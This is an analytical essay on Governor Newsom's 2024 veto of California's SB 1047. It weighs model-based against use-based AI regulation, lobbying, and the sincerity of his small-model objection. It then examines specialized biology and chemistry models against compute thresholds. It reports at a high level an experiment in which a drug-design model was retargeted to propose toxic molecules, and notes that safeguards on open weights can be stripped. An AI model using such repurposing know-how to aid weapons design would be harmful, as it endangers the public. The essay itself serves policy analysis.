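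Others wanted a stricter standard of evidence than Newsom did. The column in Communications of the ACM argues that AI laws should respond to actual or imminent harm, not conjecture. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat on the House science committee, had written to Newsom that lawmakers should focus on demonstrated harms such as deepfakes and discrimination. Newsom could not take that position in full, because he had agreed that the state must act before a catastrophe. His claim about smaller models would also fall short of that standard, since he offered no analysis of their trajectory.

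SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted. Its final text required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to reassess their safeguards every year. Newsom praised the federal AI Safety Institute for developing evidence-based guidance, which the bill would have required developers to consider. The guidance would not have been binding, but what developers had to consider would have changed as the institute's work developed.

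On the day of the veto, Newsom's office announced that leading AI researchers would help the state develop guardrails. The announcement, quoted in Strange Loop Canon's *AI bill vetoed, what's next*, promised a science-based trajectory analysis "of frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks." Frontier models are the most capable ones, and in 2024 most of them were also the largest. The study Newsom commissioned would therefore cover much the same models as SB 1047, which he had criticized for applying only to large ones.

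### Is danger in the model or in its use?

Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings is part of a wider dispute over where safety rules should apply. Safety engineers have usually taken his side. They judge a self-driving car, for example, by the roads, speeds and weather it will meet. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this approach downstream safety. Researchers who work on the most advanced models tend to ask upstream questions, which don't depend on any one setting, such as whether a model could escape human control or explain how to make a bomb.

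Timothy B. Lee defended the downstream view the day after the veto in his newsletter Understanding AI. In *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), he imagined a legislator in 1984 who foresees that criminals will use computer chips in remote-controlled bombs and hidden cameras, and so makes chip companies certify that each new chip poses no unreasonable risk. Lee thought this would be a mistake, because the same image sensor can go into a smartphone or a spy camera, and regulators can judge the danger only from the finished device. He regarded AI models as similar components, and thought regulators should ask about products, such as self-driving cars, medical apps and hiring software, and about whether a person oversees their decisions.

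Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives a more detailed reason to doubt that developers can make a model safe. A phishing email is an ordinary email that links to a malicious web page, and the page is not part of the input to the model that writes the email. To prevent phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails. Likewise, most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses placed outside the model, for instance in email filters. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also support testing models for early warning of new capabilities, which is one purpose SB 1047's assessments could have served.

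Mowshowitz took the opposite view in his line-by-line reply to the message, arguing that the ability to cause a catastrophe is a property of the model. Anyone with access to a sufficiently capable general model can quickly turn it to almost any purpose, so a rule about particular uses comes too late. Once a developer releases the weights, nobody can take them back, and terrorists and hostile governments will not obey a California rule about permitted uses. In his view, only developers, acting before release, can prevent the worst outcomes without intruding on everyone else.

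Lee and Mowshowitz agree that once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't stop others from removing the safeguards. Lee concludes that rules on models would come close to banning large open-weight models, which he considers a reason not to have such rules. Mowshowitz thinks such rules are needed because the safeguards can be removed. They disagree mostly about how bad the worst misuse could be. As a reader commented under Lee's article, regulating finished products is enough if AI will only ever be as dangerous as computer chips, but if it could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, governments should control its components as they control fissile material.

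Which rules work best also depends on who causes the harm. A hospital that relies on a model to read scans can lose its license, and regulators can tell it what to check. Rules on use suit this case well, and the size of the model hardly matters. Someone trying to make a nerve agent is already breaking the law, so a rule against using AI for it would add little. The settings Newsom listed mostly involve users like the hospital, while SB 1047 was mainly about people trying to make such weapons and about models that slip out of human control. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes the sensible middle position that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. On that view, Newsom had found a gap that other laws should fill, which is a weak reason to veto SB 1047.

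The deployment argument is also hard to reconcile with Newsom's claim that smaller models can be more dangerous. If danger comes from use, a small model is not inherently more dangerous than a large one, and neither is inherently safe. But if some specialist tools are dangerous whoever holds them, danger depends partly on the model, and rules for developers make sense. The two arguments are consistent only if he meant ordinary models used in high-stakes settings.

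### What rules on use would cost

Dean Ball welcomed the veto because he thought SB 1047 tried to do too much at once, but he also sharply criticized the alternative Newsom seemed to prefer. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he warned that rules for "high-stakes" uses tend to spread because American policymakers apply the phrase to practically everything valuable. His example was "critical infrastructure," which in practice includes casinos and ballparks as well as power plants.

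Ball thought California had already shown the effects of this approach. Under Newsom's 2023 executive order, companies bidding for state contracts had to document their uses of generative AI. Ball compared this to asking an applicant to list every way it uses computers. In the podcast discussion, he predicted that some bidders would do the work on paper instead. He considered ordinary businesses finding new uses for AI a form of innovation, and thought paperwork on each use would discourage them even if the developers of new models faced no rules.

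Regulating deployment is awkward for Newsom, who had objected to SB 1047 partly because he thought it would hinder innovation. SB 1047 would have applied to a handful of very large developers, while rules on deployment would apply to every clinic, school and small firm that uses AI for an important decision. Lee admitted that regulating systems could easily be stricter and more burdensome than SB 1047, though he still thought it would lead to clearer debates. Mowshowitz expected something like the EU's AI Act, with a growing list of forbidden and required behaviors, and thought the start-ups and academics that SB 1047 exempted would suffer most.

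Rozenshtein thought Ball's warning was too broad. He saw rules for particular uses as the only realistic future for AI regulation, and gave an example from his own profession: lawyers who use AI to write briefs must still check that the cases it cites exist. Dentists presumably need different rules, and he argued that regulators should write these sector by sector, weighing costs against benefits.

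Pressed on this, Ball distinguished "use-based" rules from what he calls conduct-based regulation. A use-based regulator assumes that AI needs new rules in every industry and writes them in advance. A conduct-based regulator starts from existing law, which already forbids harms such as fraud and negligence, and adds to it only when a gap shows up in practice. His example of a gap was malicious deepfakes, which some states protect people against poorly. Rozenshtein's lawyers fit the conduct-based approach because their duty to check citations is older than AI.

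Conduct-based regulation avoids most of the paperwork Ball feared, but it waits for harm before adding rules. Newsom had just written that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. For catastrophic risks, Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, whistleblowers and transparency at the leading laboratories. These would all regulate the companies that build the most advanced models, which Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for singling out.

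## How supporters and opponents read the veto, and whether its reason was sincere

On the day of the veto, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far." Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd," and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change it. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, published his statement with their own in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Other supporters went further and said that Newsom did not mean what he had written about smaller models.

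### Supporters who did not believe it

The bill's sponsors ignored the small-model argument and talked about the tech industry's power. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed a "deep pocketed tech industry" that wanted to keep regulators away. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, made the same argument in *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024), as did the newsletter Transformer in *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*.

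Others criticized the sentence about smaller models. Mowshowitz collected several of their posts on his blog, thezvi. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether "one single person in the state of California" believed that this was Newsom's real reason. She thought there were reasonable arguments against SB 1047 but that this wasn't one of them, since targeting the most expensive models kept barriers low for start-ups. She believed Newsom had given in to lobbyists and would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too. Michael Cohen said that a governor who found the bill too narrow could have told Wiener's office so at any time.

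Mowshowitz was certain that Newsom would have been less likely to sign the same bill with a lower threshold, or with none. He offered three other motives for the veto: worry about the industry, successful lobbying, and presidential ambition. He also noted that Newsom had worried weeks earlier that the bill would discourage small players, but now faulted it for leaving them out.

Scott Alexander expressed the strongest doubt that the veto's stated reason was sincere. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which drew on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, he wrote that the constituency for rejecting SB 1047 because it spared small models "is zero."

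The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had used the small-model objection against the bill in April, but it never asked for rules on small models. Ashwinee Panda, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, called the veto message "remarkably prescient" on this point, because dangerous capabilities would start to appear in small models as more developers used distillation. But Panda was agreeing with the claim about small models, not saying that it justified a veto. Nobody seems to have wanted the bill that would follow from that claim, one that covered small models.

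One of Alexander's sources offered a kinder reading, that Newsom meant the state should regulate finished applications, as Timothy Lee wanted. Alexander answered, as Mowshowitz did, that terrorists won't comply with California regulations.

### What the opponents celebrated

The bill's opponents were delighted by the veto, and hardly any of them mentioned small models. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thanking Newsom for siding with economic growth and "freedom to compute" over "safetyism." According to a news report that the blog meetrajeshwar (2024) reposted as *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman praised the governor's leadership, and Ron Conway, an investor who had supported Newsom for years, promised to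 help him write a "responsible and safe" framework.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, represents San Francisco and had opposed the bill. She thanked Newsom for recognizing a responsibility to enable "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than big tech, to dominate AI. Her praise is hard to reconcile with the veto message, because small entrepreneurs and academics build smaller models, and Newsom had just criticized the bill for giving such models no duties. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, pointed out that the exemption for small models had been meant as a proxy for small companies, and joked that California's Democrats were not trying very hard to coordinate.

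In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Representative Lofgren repeated what she had argued all summer, that rules should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should write them. Seven other California Democrats had signed her August letter to Newsom, which also defended open-source AI (in this debate, mostly open-weight models). None of the passages that reporters quoted from the letter are about dangerous small models.

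The computer scientist Andrew Ng came closest to Newsom's wording. His letter *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024) opened with "We won!" and called the bill's requirements "security theater," which resembles the governor's worry about a false sense of security. But Ng objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its applications and that the dangers it addressed were speculative. He quoted Newsom's line about empirical analysis with approval but left out the line about smaller models, which would have fit poorly in a letter celebrating a victory for open source.

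Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI professor, wrote in August that the bill would devastate open-source developers. On the day of the veto, Newsom named her one of the leaders of his new expert effort. In his announcement, she spoke of using scientific evidence to foster innovation and reduce risk.

Companies had objected to the bill before the veto. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener in August that it would hinder innovation and investment and create "arbitrary obstacles." OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in a letter quoted in Michigan Public's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, and Arun Subramaniyan, founder of the start-up Articul8, who wrote to Legal Dive after the veto, both repeated the familiar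 complaint that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models. These critics argued that the bill covered too much or blamed the wrong people, and extending it to smaller models would have strengthened all of their complaints.

### The one reader who took part of it at face value

Mowshowitz looked for somebody who believed Newsom and found only Dean Ball, "for at least some of the words." Ball seems to have believed Newsom's promise to regulate AI further, and perhaps his preference for rules about use. If he had thought Newsom was bluffing, he would have had little reason to warn against use-based rules in his newsletter article on what might follow the veto.

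Ball was more cynical about the veto's timing. He thought the veto had been obvious since mid-September, and that Newsom had probably timed it for a Sunday when the San Francisco 49ers were playing so that few people would notice. Samuel Hammond, another policy analyst, teased him for trusting the governor's stated aims while distrusting his timing. The football theory is weak, because Newsom's deadline was the next day, he was working through hundreds of bills that weekend, and he issued a long press release with the veto.

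Jack Clark of Anthropic also answered as if the message were sincere, saying he was glad that Newsom agreed on the need to find the right rules. Mowshowitz read this as diplomacy from a company that would have to deal with the governor again the following year. He was probably right, and Wiener may also have been diplomatic, since he would need Newsom's signature on his next bill.

### What Newsom said in September

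On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, Newsom discussed the bill at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. He spoke of its "outsized impact" and of "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community," according to Fortune (2024). Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) quotes him on California's position in AI: "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." He added that signing the wrong bills over several years could profoundly damage the state's competitiveness, and that some of the other AI bills on his desk were "more surgical."

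Before the veto, Newsom favored surgical bills, which seems inconsistent with rejecting one for being too narrow. His remark about open source is also hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with the small-model argument. Someone could worry that SB 1047 would deter Meta from releasing large open-weight models and also believe that it overlooked a few dangerous specialist tools. But most open-source developers work with models far below the bill's threshold, and wider coverage would have affected them directly.

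Newsom had already raised other parts of the veto message in public. At Dreamforce he said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and in the message he contrasted SB 1047 with guidance on "demonstrable risks." He also acknowledged at Dreamforce a deep sense of responsibility for the more extreme dangers, which even AI's strongest promoters worried about, and in the message he accepted that California must act on them. None of his remarks that reporters published that month made the message's point about small models.

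Newsom also did not sound as if he had a settled objection. In an interview for the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he described listening backstage while two leaders in the field argued about whether he should sign. He said a bill like this one depends on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive that person is. The bill's threshold had been in place since February. If its narrowness was a decisive flaw, he either had not noticed it by mid-September or did not think it worth mentioning.

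After Newsom's Dreamforce remarks on 17 September, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket lowered the chance that he would sign the bill from 46 to 20 percent that day, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz used this shift to test whether the bill threatened the industry. Technology shares barely moved that day or on the first trading day after the veto, so he concluded that investors expected no substantial effect. The test can only rule out a large effect. If signing the bill would have cut Nvidia's value by 2 percent, a 26-point fall in the odds should have raised its share price by about half a percent, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary daily trading. In any case, the test concerns whether Newsom's fear for the industry was justified, and he could have sincerely held that fear even if it was mistaken.

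### Who lobbied, and what they spent

Piper and others said that lobbyists had bought the outcome, but the filed figures are less dramatic than that accusation. CalMatters found in state filings that Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, almost 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023. But $9.75 million of this went to two organizations that ran advertisements against bills that would have made Google pay news publishers. That leaves about $950,000 for everything else, and Google listed more than 30 bills without saying how much it spent on each. Meta spent nearly $366,000 in the same quarter.

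The Los Angeles Times reports that Google and Facebook spent a combined total of nearly $800,000 from January to June, again on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. Together these sums come to about $2.1 million over nine months. That is the most the two companies could have spent on SB 1047 outside the publishers' fight, and they probably spent only a fraction of it on the bill. Wiener, who had reason to complain, said of Google's effort against his bill in the Capitol that "it was not a tidal wave of activity," and that the company had done more of its arguing online.

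The ceiling does not include Andreessen Horowitz, whose campaign attracted the most attention. Transformer reported in *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* that the firm set up stopsb1047.com, a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Lovely writes in *Lies and deception*, an opinion piece strongly critical of the firm, that it also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. The news report on meetrajeshwar supports this in general terms. According to the news report, opponents hired leading lobbying firms, and some of the people who ran them had ties to Newsom. Such access can matter more than a large budget, and it would not appear in spending reports.

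Lovely's account also suggests how Newsom might have come to sincerely fear for open source. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill's shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, although Wiener had said, and later amended the bill to make clear, that developers need not be able to shut down copies outside their control. Li repeated the claim in her August article without mentioning that the firm had invested in her start-up. Pelosi cited Li and the House Democrats, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House Democrats. By September Newsom could have heard the same mistaken claim from an investor, a famous scientist and a former Speaker, and taken it for independent agreement. *Open Letter*, a petition asking him for a veto, had also warned of a "chilling effect," but the phrase is common enough that his using it proves little.

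Lobbying could also have brought the small-model argument to Newsom. KQED reported that many technology companies had spent a year lobbying him and legislators alongside the California Chamber of Commerce, which had already used the argument against the bill. Nobody has shown that his staff got it that way.

Supporters also lobbied Newsom. The sponsors counted more than 4,000 supporters who called his office in September, and more than 125 people in the entertainment business signed a letter asking him to sign the bill, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. Any governor would have faced heavy lobbying over a bill this prominent, and lobbyists sometimes succeed by persuading people, so the lobbying alone doesn't show whether his reason was sincere.

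### The request nobody made

The strongest evidence against the sincerity of the small-model reason is that Newsom's office apparently did not raise it with Wiener while the bill was in the legislature. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his office during that time. He had met Andreessen Horowitz, opponents at Stanford and the large technology companies, and had changed the bill in response to criticism. Until June, the bill contained a performance test that could have covered some models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Nobody has reported that Newsom's staff objected to its removal.

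Wiener has a stake in the matter, and a governor may prefer to stay out of a bill until it reaches him. If we guess that there was an even chance Newsom would have kept quiet despite caring a great deal about small models, his silence only doubles the odds that he didn't care. But his behavior on another bill makes the silence harder to excuse. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, he rejected a measure requiring human operators in heavy self-driving trucks, and wrote that he had offered several amendments which its supporters had not accepted. His SB 1047 message contains no such claim, though it would have been a good answer to Cohen.

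### Ambition and the tax base

Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told reporters that a politician who might run for president in four to eight years would be afraid to upset technology donors. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 attempt to recall him from office. One of them, Conway, who gave $200,000 by Alexander's account, had also helped organize the industry against the recall. These gifts came three years before SB 1047, so they show a friendship but can't have been payment for the veto.

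Ambition could also have led Newsom to sign. In a poll that the AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, worded with Dean Ball, 62 percent of Californians favored SB 1047 and 25 percent opposed it. But few of them were likely to base their vote on it, and the donors cared a great deal. A politician in that position would want to veto the bill while sounding tougher on AI than its author, and the sentence about smaller models let Newsom do that. But a governor who sincerely wanted a different kind of AI law would also have tried to sound serious about safety, so the tone of the message is consistent with either motive.

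A less personal motive is easier to document. California relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and the fortunes of the technology industry have pushed the state budget from surplus to deficit. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organized opposition from that industry, and called him "quite risk-averse." The political scientist Thad Kousser suggested that people in Sacramento could not predict what SB 1047 would do, heard many people call it dangerous, and decided that a veto was safer. Both explanations fit what Newsom said at Dreamforce, and neither assumes that he was corrupt or that he was persuaded by the objection about smaller models.

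### What speaks for the governor

Newsom's record that month is better evidence of sincerity than his critics allowed. On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office counted 17 AI bills that he had signed in 30 days, though its own list has 18 (*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). One requires health care providers to tell patients when generative AI has written clinical messages to them. Another requires health insurers that use AI in treatment decisions to base them on the patient's own medical history. As the office described them, these duties depend on what the AI is doing, not on its size, which is the principle he defended in the veto message.

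Alexander dismissed the bills as cover for the veto. That may explain some of the publicity, but the governor had also signed laws that the industry fought. In 2024 he approved limits on "addictive feeds" for minors over the opposition of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. He was angry when NetChoice, another trade association, sued to block a children's privacy law he had signed in 2022. His dislike of rules applied without regard to setting is older. The Los Angeles Times traces part of his interest in politics to a city regulation that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop.

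Newsom also expanded the work of the state's Office of Emergency Services, which was already studying with frontier model companies how generative AI might threaten the energy supply. He signed a bill requiring the office to assess threats to critical infrastructure, including any that could cause mass casualties, and ordered it to examine water systems in the coming year and communications soon after. Of his actions that day, this came closest to addressing the danger he had described, because an assessment of a water system can consider an attack planned with a model of any size. But it did not require developers of small models to test them.

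The expert group is more ambiguous evidence of Newsom's sincerity. Olle found it "ironic" that he had put outspoken opponents of the bill in charge of designing safeguards. Li answered that if start-up founders and academics had a conflict of interest, so did the big companies, which had always had the most say. That is a fair reply to the charge of bias, but it doesn't mention the investment by Andreessen Horowitz. Whatever Newsom intended, the group completed its work. Its leaders reported on their assignment that December in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), and the California Governor's Office (2025) released their final report the following June.

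His staff's later statements support the view that Newsom was sincere about regulation in general, but they are not evidence that he believed the argument about model size. His spokesman Bob Salladay pointed to the other AI bills and said that the governor rejected a "friend-or-enemy framing" of the industry. Dee Dee Myers, his economic development director, said that he wanted smart rules and a thoughtful process. The press release on the veto said that SB 1047 fell short of a "comprehensive" solution, but it quoted the veto message's passage about high-risk settings rather than its sentence about small models.

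Newsom's preference for regulating how AI is used also had limits. In 2025 he vetoed a bill on companion chatbots for young people after technology groups campaigned against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). The bill covered a sensitive use and a vulnerable group, the kind of regulation his 2024 message seemed to invite. Newsom said the state could not prepare children for AI by preventing them from using it altogether. He may simply have thought the bill too blunt, but his decision again matched the industry's preference.

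### Believing the argument, and being right

Newsom probably did believe that smaller models might be dangerous, since the claim was modest and already in circulation, and he gave up nothing by believing it. But the evidence that this belief made him veto the bill is very weak. If Wiener had added a lower threshold in August, every group pressing Newsom for a veto would have pressed harder, and his own worry about open source would have grown.

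Whether Newsom was sincere doesn't settle whether his argument is right. Supporters of the bill sometimes reasoned that the argument was nonsense because nobody believed it was his real reason, which doesn't follow. Piper's point about start-ups is a good reason to spare small developers the expense, but it doesn't make their models safe. A politician looking for a respectable excuse will usually pick one that is hard to refute, so a pretext is a little more likely than a random argument to contain some truth. Whether this one does depends on what small models can do.

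### What each explanation predicts

The competing accounts of his motive lead to different expectations about the next AI safety bill he would sign.

| If the main reason for the veto was | the next bill he signs should |
|---|---|
| the gap for smaller models | put duties on some models below 10^26 operations, through a lower threshold, a performance test or a special rule for biology |
| protecting the industry, with the gap as a pretext | cost developers less than SB 1047 and leave smaller companies alone |
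| protecting the industry, with the gap as a real but minor concern that read well at the top | do the same, perhaps with a study or periodic review of the threshold |

A year later, the California Governor's Office (2025) announced that Newsom had signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the idea that he vetoed SB 1047 because it left out smaller models. A governor can sign only what the legislature sends him, and the experts he consulted might have changed his mind. But he had a year to ask for wider coverage, a working group he had chosen, and a bill's author who was eager to pass something.

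SB 53 doesn't show whether Newsom's objection about smaller models was a pretext or a sincere but minor concern, since he would likely have signed much the same law in either case. A minor concern seems more likely. The belief is easy to hold, so he had no need to fake it, and he has favored rules that consider context in bills he signed as well as in speeches. The objection's prominence makes sense because it let him reject a safety bill on safety grounds, and reporters put "false sense of security" near the top of their stories.

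Alexander, one of the cynics, correctly predicted that no stricter bill covering small models would follow. He also compared the new committee to O. J. Simpson's promise to find the real killer. That was too pessimistic, because the experts reported within nine months, and three months later Newsom signed a frontier AI law that drew on their work.

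## Specialized biology and chemistry models as a test of the objection

If Newsom meant specialist tools, the best-known evidence for his claim was a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues. It described an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company run by Ekins that uses AI to propose new medicines. The company's drug-design model normally scores a molecule lower if it is likely to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on security risks from new chemistry and biology, the team made the model favor toxicity instead. In under six hours, on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's cutoff. Some were known chemical warfare agents that had not been in the training data. The team's software predicted that some of the new molecules would be more lethal than known agents.

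The experiment took very little computing power. A server with eight A100 chips running at full rated speed for six hours performs about 5 × 10^19 operations, and SB 1047's threshold was nearly two million times higher.

The team briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on the work, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Ekins presented it again at a federal seminar on 11 July 2024, eleven weeks before the veto, under the heading "The Dark Side of AI" (Ekins, 2024, *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*).

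The toxicity figures were only predictions, however. The team made none of the molecules and did not check whether a chemist could make them. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre," since the world already has plenty of them. This objection is strong because anyone able to make an untested molecule could probably make a known poison, and would know that it worked. The experiment showed that one early step, proposing candidates, had become easy.

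Legislators later used the experiment to support the opposite of Newsom's argument. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed it under the risks of frontier models in its analysis of SB 53, although the company's drug-design model was very different from a frontier model and the bill doesn't cover narrow models.

### A lower threshold for biology

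Federal policy already had a rule for specialized models when Newsom wrote his message. President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data," the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. This was a thousandth of the general threshold. At the rate Heim and Koessler used, a training run of that size would cost about $70,000.

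The order shows that a law based on compute can cover specialist tools, although the drafters of SB 1047 did not include its threshold. It is less clear that the threshold worked.

John Halstead of the AI policy organization GovAI counted the models the threshold affected while the order was still in force. His *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* found only three publicly known models that appeared to exceed 10^23 operations: xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3, which work with proteins, and Galactica, a language model for science. That count is probably too high. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* that Galactica likely fell outside the rule because most of its training data was not biological. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap built xTrimoPGLM-100B, so an American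 reporting rule presumably had little effect on them. That leaves ESM3, which would explain why Halstead also says in the article that the threshold may have applied to a single existing model.

The word "primarily" created a larger gap. Epoch AI pointed out that a developer could train a general model on every known protein sequence without making it primarily biological. A model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from about ten trillion tokens. Public databases hold around seven billion distinct protein sequences. If each has 300 letters and each letter is one token, they come to about two trillion tokens, or a fifth of the total. Such a model could match a specialist tool's abilities in biology, yet the order would not have required its developer to report it until training passed 10^26 operations.

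The order also had no lower threshold for chemistry. The Collaborations Pharmaceuticals model, the most famous example of a dangerous specialist model, was trained on drug-like molecules, not biological sequences. The 10^23 rule, the only American compute rule written for specialist models, would therefore not have applied to it at any size.

### How far below 10^26 these models are

By 2026 there were far more biological models to examine. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Epoch AI could estimate training compute for only a small subset, with estimates ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 operations. A single A100 at full speed would perform 10^17 operations in about five minutes, while 10^24 is a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold.

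Published details allow a rough estimate of the computation used to train Evo 2, a leading model of DNA. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens, each token being one letter of DNA. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, which gives 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Evo 2 has an unusual design, so the figure is approximate, but the same rule gives 6 × 10^23 for xTrimoPGLM-100B, which matches Epoch AI's own estimate.

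| Model | What it models | Training compute (operations) | Times below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, larger version | DNA | about 2.2 × 10^24 | 45 |
| ESM3 | proteins | above 10^23, at most about 10^24 | 100 to 1,000 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | proteins | about 6 × 10^23 | 170 |
| Evo 2, smaller version | DNA | about 1 × 10^23 | 1,000 |
| ESM2-15B | proteins | at least 10^22 | up to 10,000 |

The range for ESM3 combines Halstead's finding that it passed 10^23 with Epoch AI's upper figure for biological models. Tools that predict one property of a protein, such as the structure predictor AlphaFold, are smaller still. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models, which learn from sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, use about ten times as much compute as these specialized tools.

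The gap has not closed, though in early 2024 it was reasonable to expect that it would. Epoch AI calculated that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over the previous six years. At ninefold a year, a successor to xTrimoPGLM-100B would have reached 10^26 operations by late 2025, but none did. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and then a marked slowdown. Epoch AI now thinks that progress depends more on the quantity and quality of biological data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for the abilities that someone could misuse.

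Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people, out of its training data. They then tested whether the model could predict the effect of mutations on proteins from viruses that infect humans, and found no correlation between its scores and laboratory measurements. The same model trained with the same compute on a different collection of genomes might be more dangerous. A compute threshold would treat both the same, whether it was set at 10^26 or 10^23 operations.

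### What risk assessments have found

When Halstead wrote, nobody had published an assessment of the risk from biological tools. But Smith, Rose and colleagues had already warned in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* that these "narrow but highly capable" tools could help with several of the steps toward a biological weapon. Newsom was repeating a view that some specialists held but had not yet tested systematically.

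The fullest attempt since then is the Global Risk Index, by the research organization RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, explain that it scores each tool on the abilities relevant to misuse, on its maturity and on how easily people can get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarizes the results for 57 state-of-the-art tools:

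- 13 were "Red," meaning high concern. Several of these had functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic virus escape immunity.
- 15 were "Amber," meaning that someone should assess them case by case.
- The other 29 fell into neither group.

These results are the best support for Newsom's sentence. Every biological model for which Epoch AI has an estimate was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the Red tools almost certainly were too. The index omits the names of the tools it covers, which is a sensible precaution but prevents outsiders from checking the tools' compute or disputing their scores.

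The index can't establish the whole claim, however. A Red rating is a judgment about what a tool can do, not a measurement of how much more likely it makes an attack. RAND and its partner also chose advanced tools, so it doesn't follow that 23 percent of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database would score Red. Most importantly, the index compares biological tools with one another and not with the large general models that SB 1047 covered. *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026), a presentation by a RAND Europe researcher, calls biological design tools "a different threat surface" from language models. Newsom claimed that smaller models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and knowing that the threats differ in kind doesn't show whether he was right.

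There is better evidence that developers rarely check these models for risks. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 95 percent of frontier language models and in 1.4 percent of the other models in its database. Only 2.5 percent of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and most of those were frontier language models. Epoch AI used language models to sift about 34,000 search results and extract most of the details. Its staff checked every entry that listed safeguards but not all the entries that listed none, so the true share may be somewhat higher than 1.4 percent. Even a share five times higher would be far below 95 percent.

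Safeguards may also be weaker for these tools than for chatbots. Developers have released the weights of about 23 percent of the models in the database and the code for running 58 percent of them. They restrict only 3.8 percent to an online service they control. Brixi and colleagues released everything for Evo 2, including its weights and training data. Epoch AI warns that if a developer leaves dangerous data out of training but shares the weights, others can restore the missing ability by fine-tuning.

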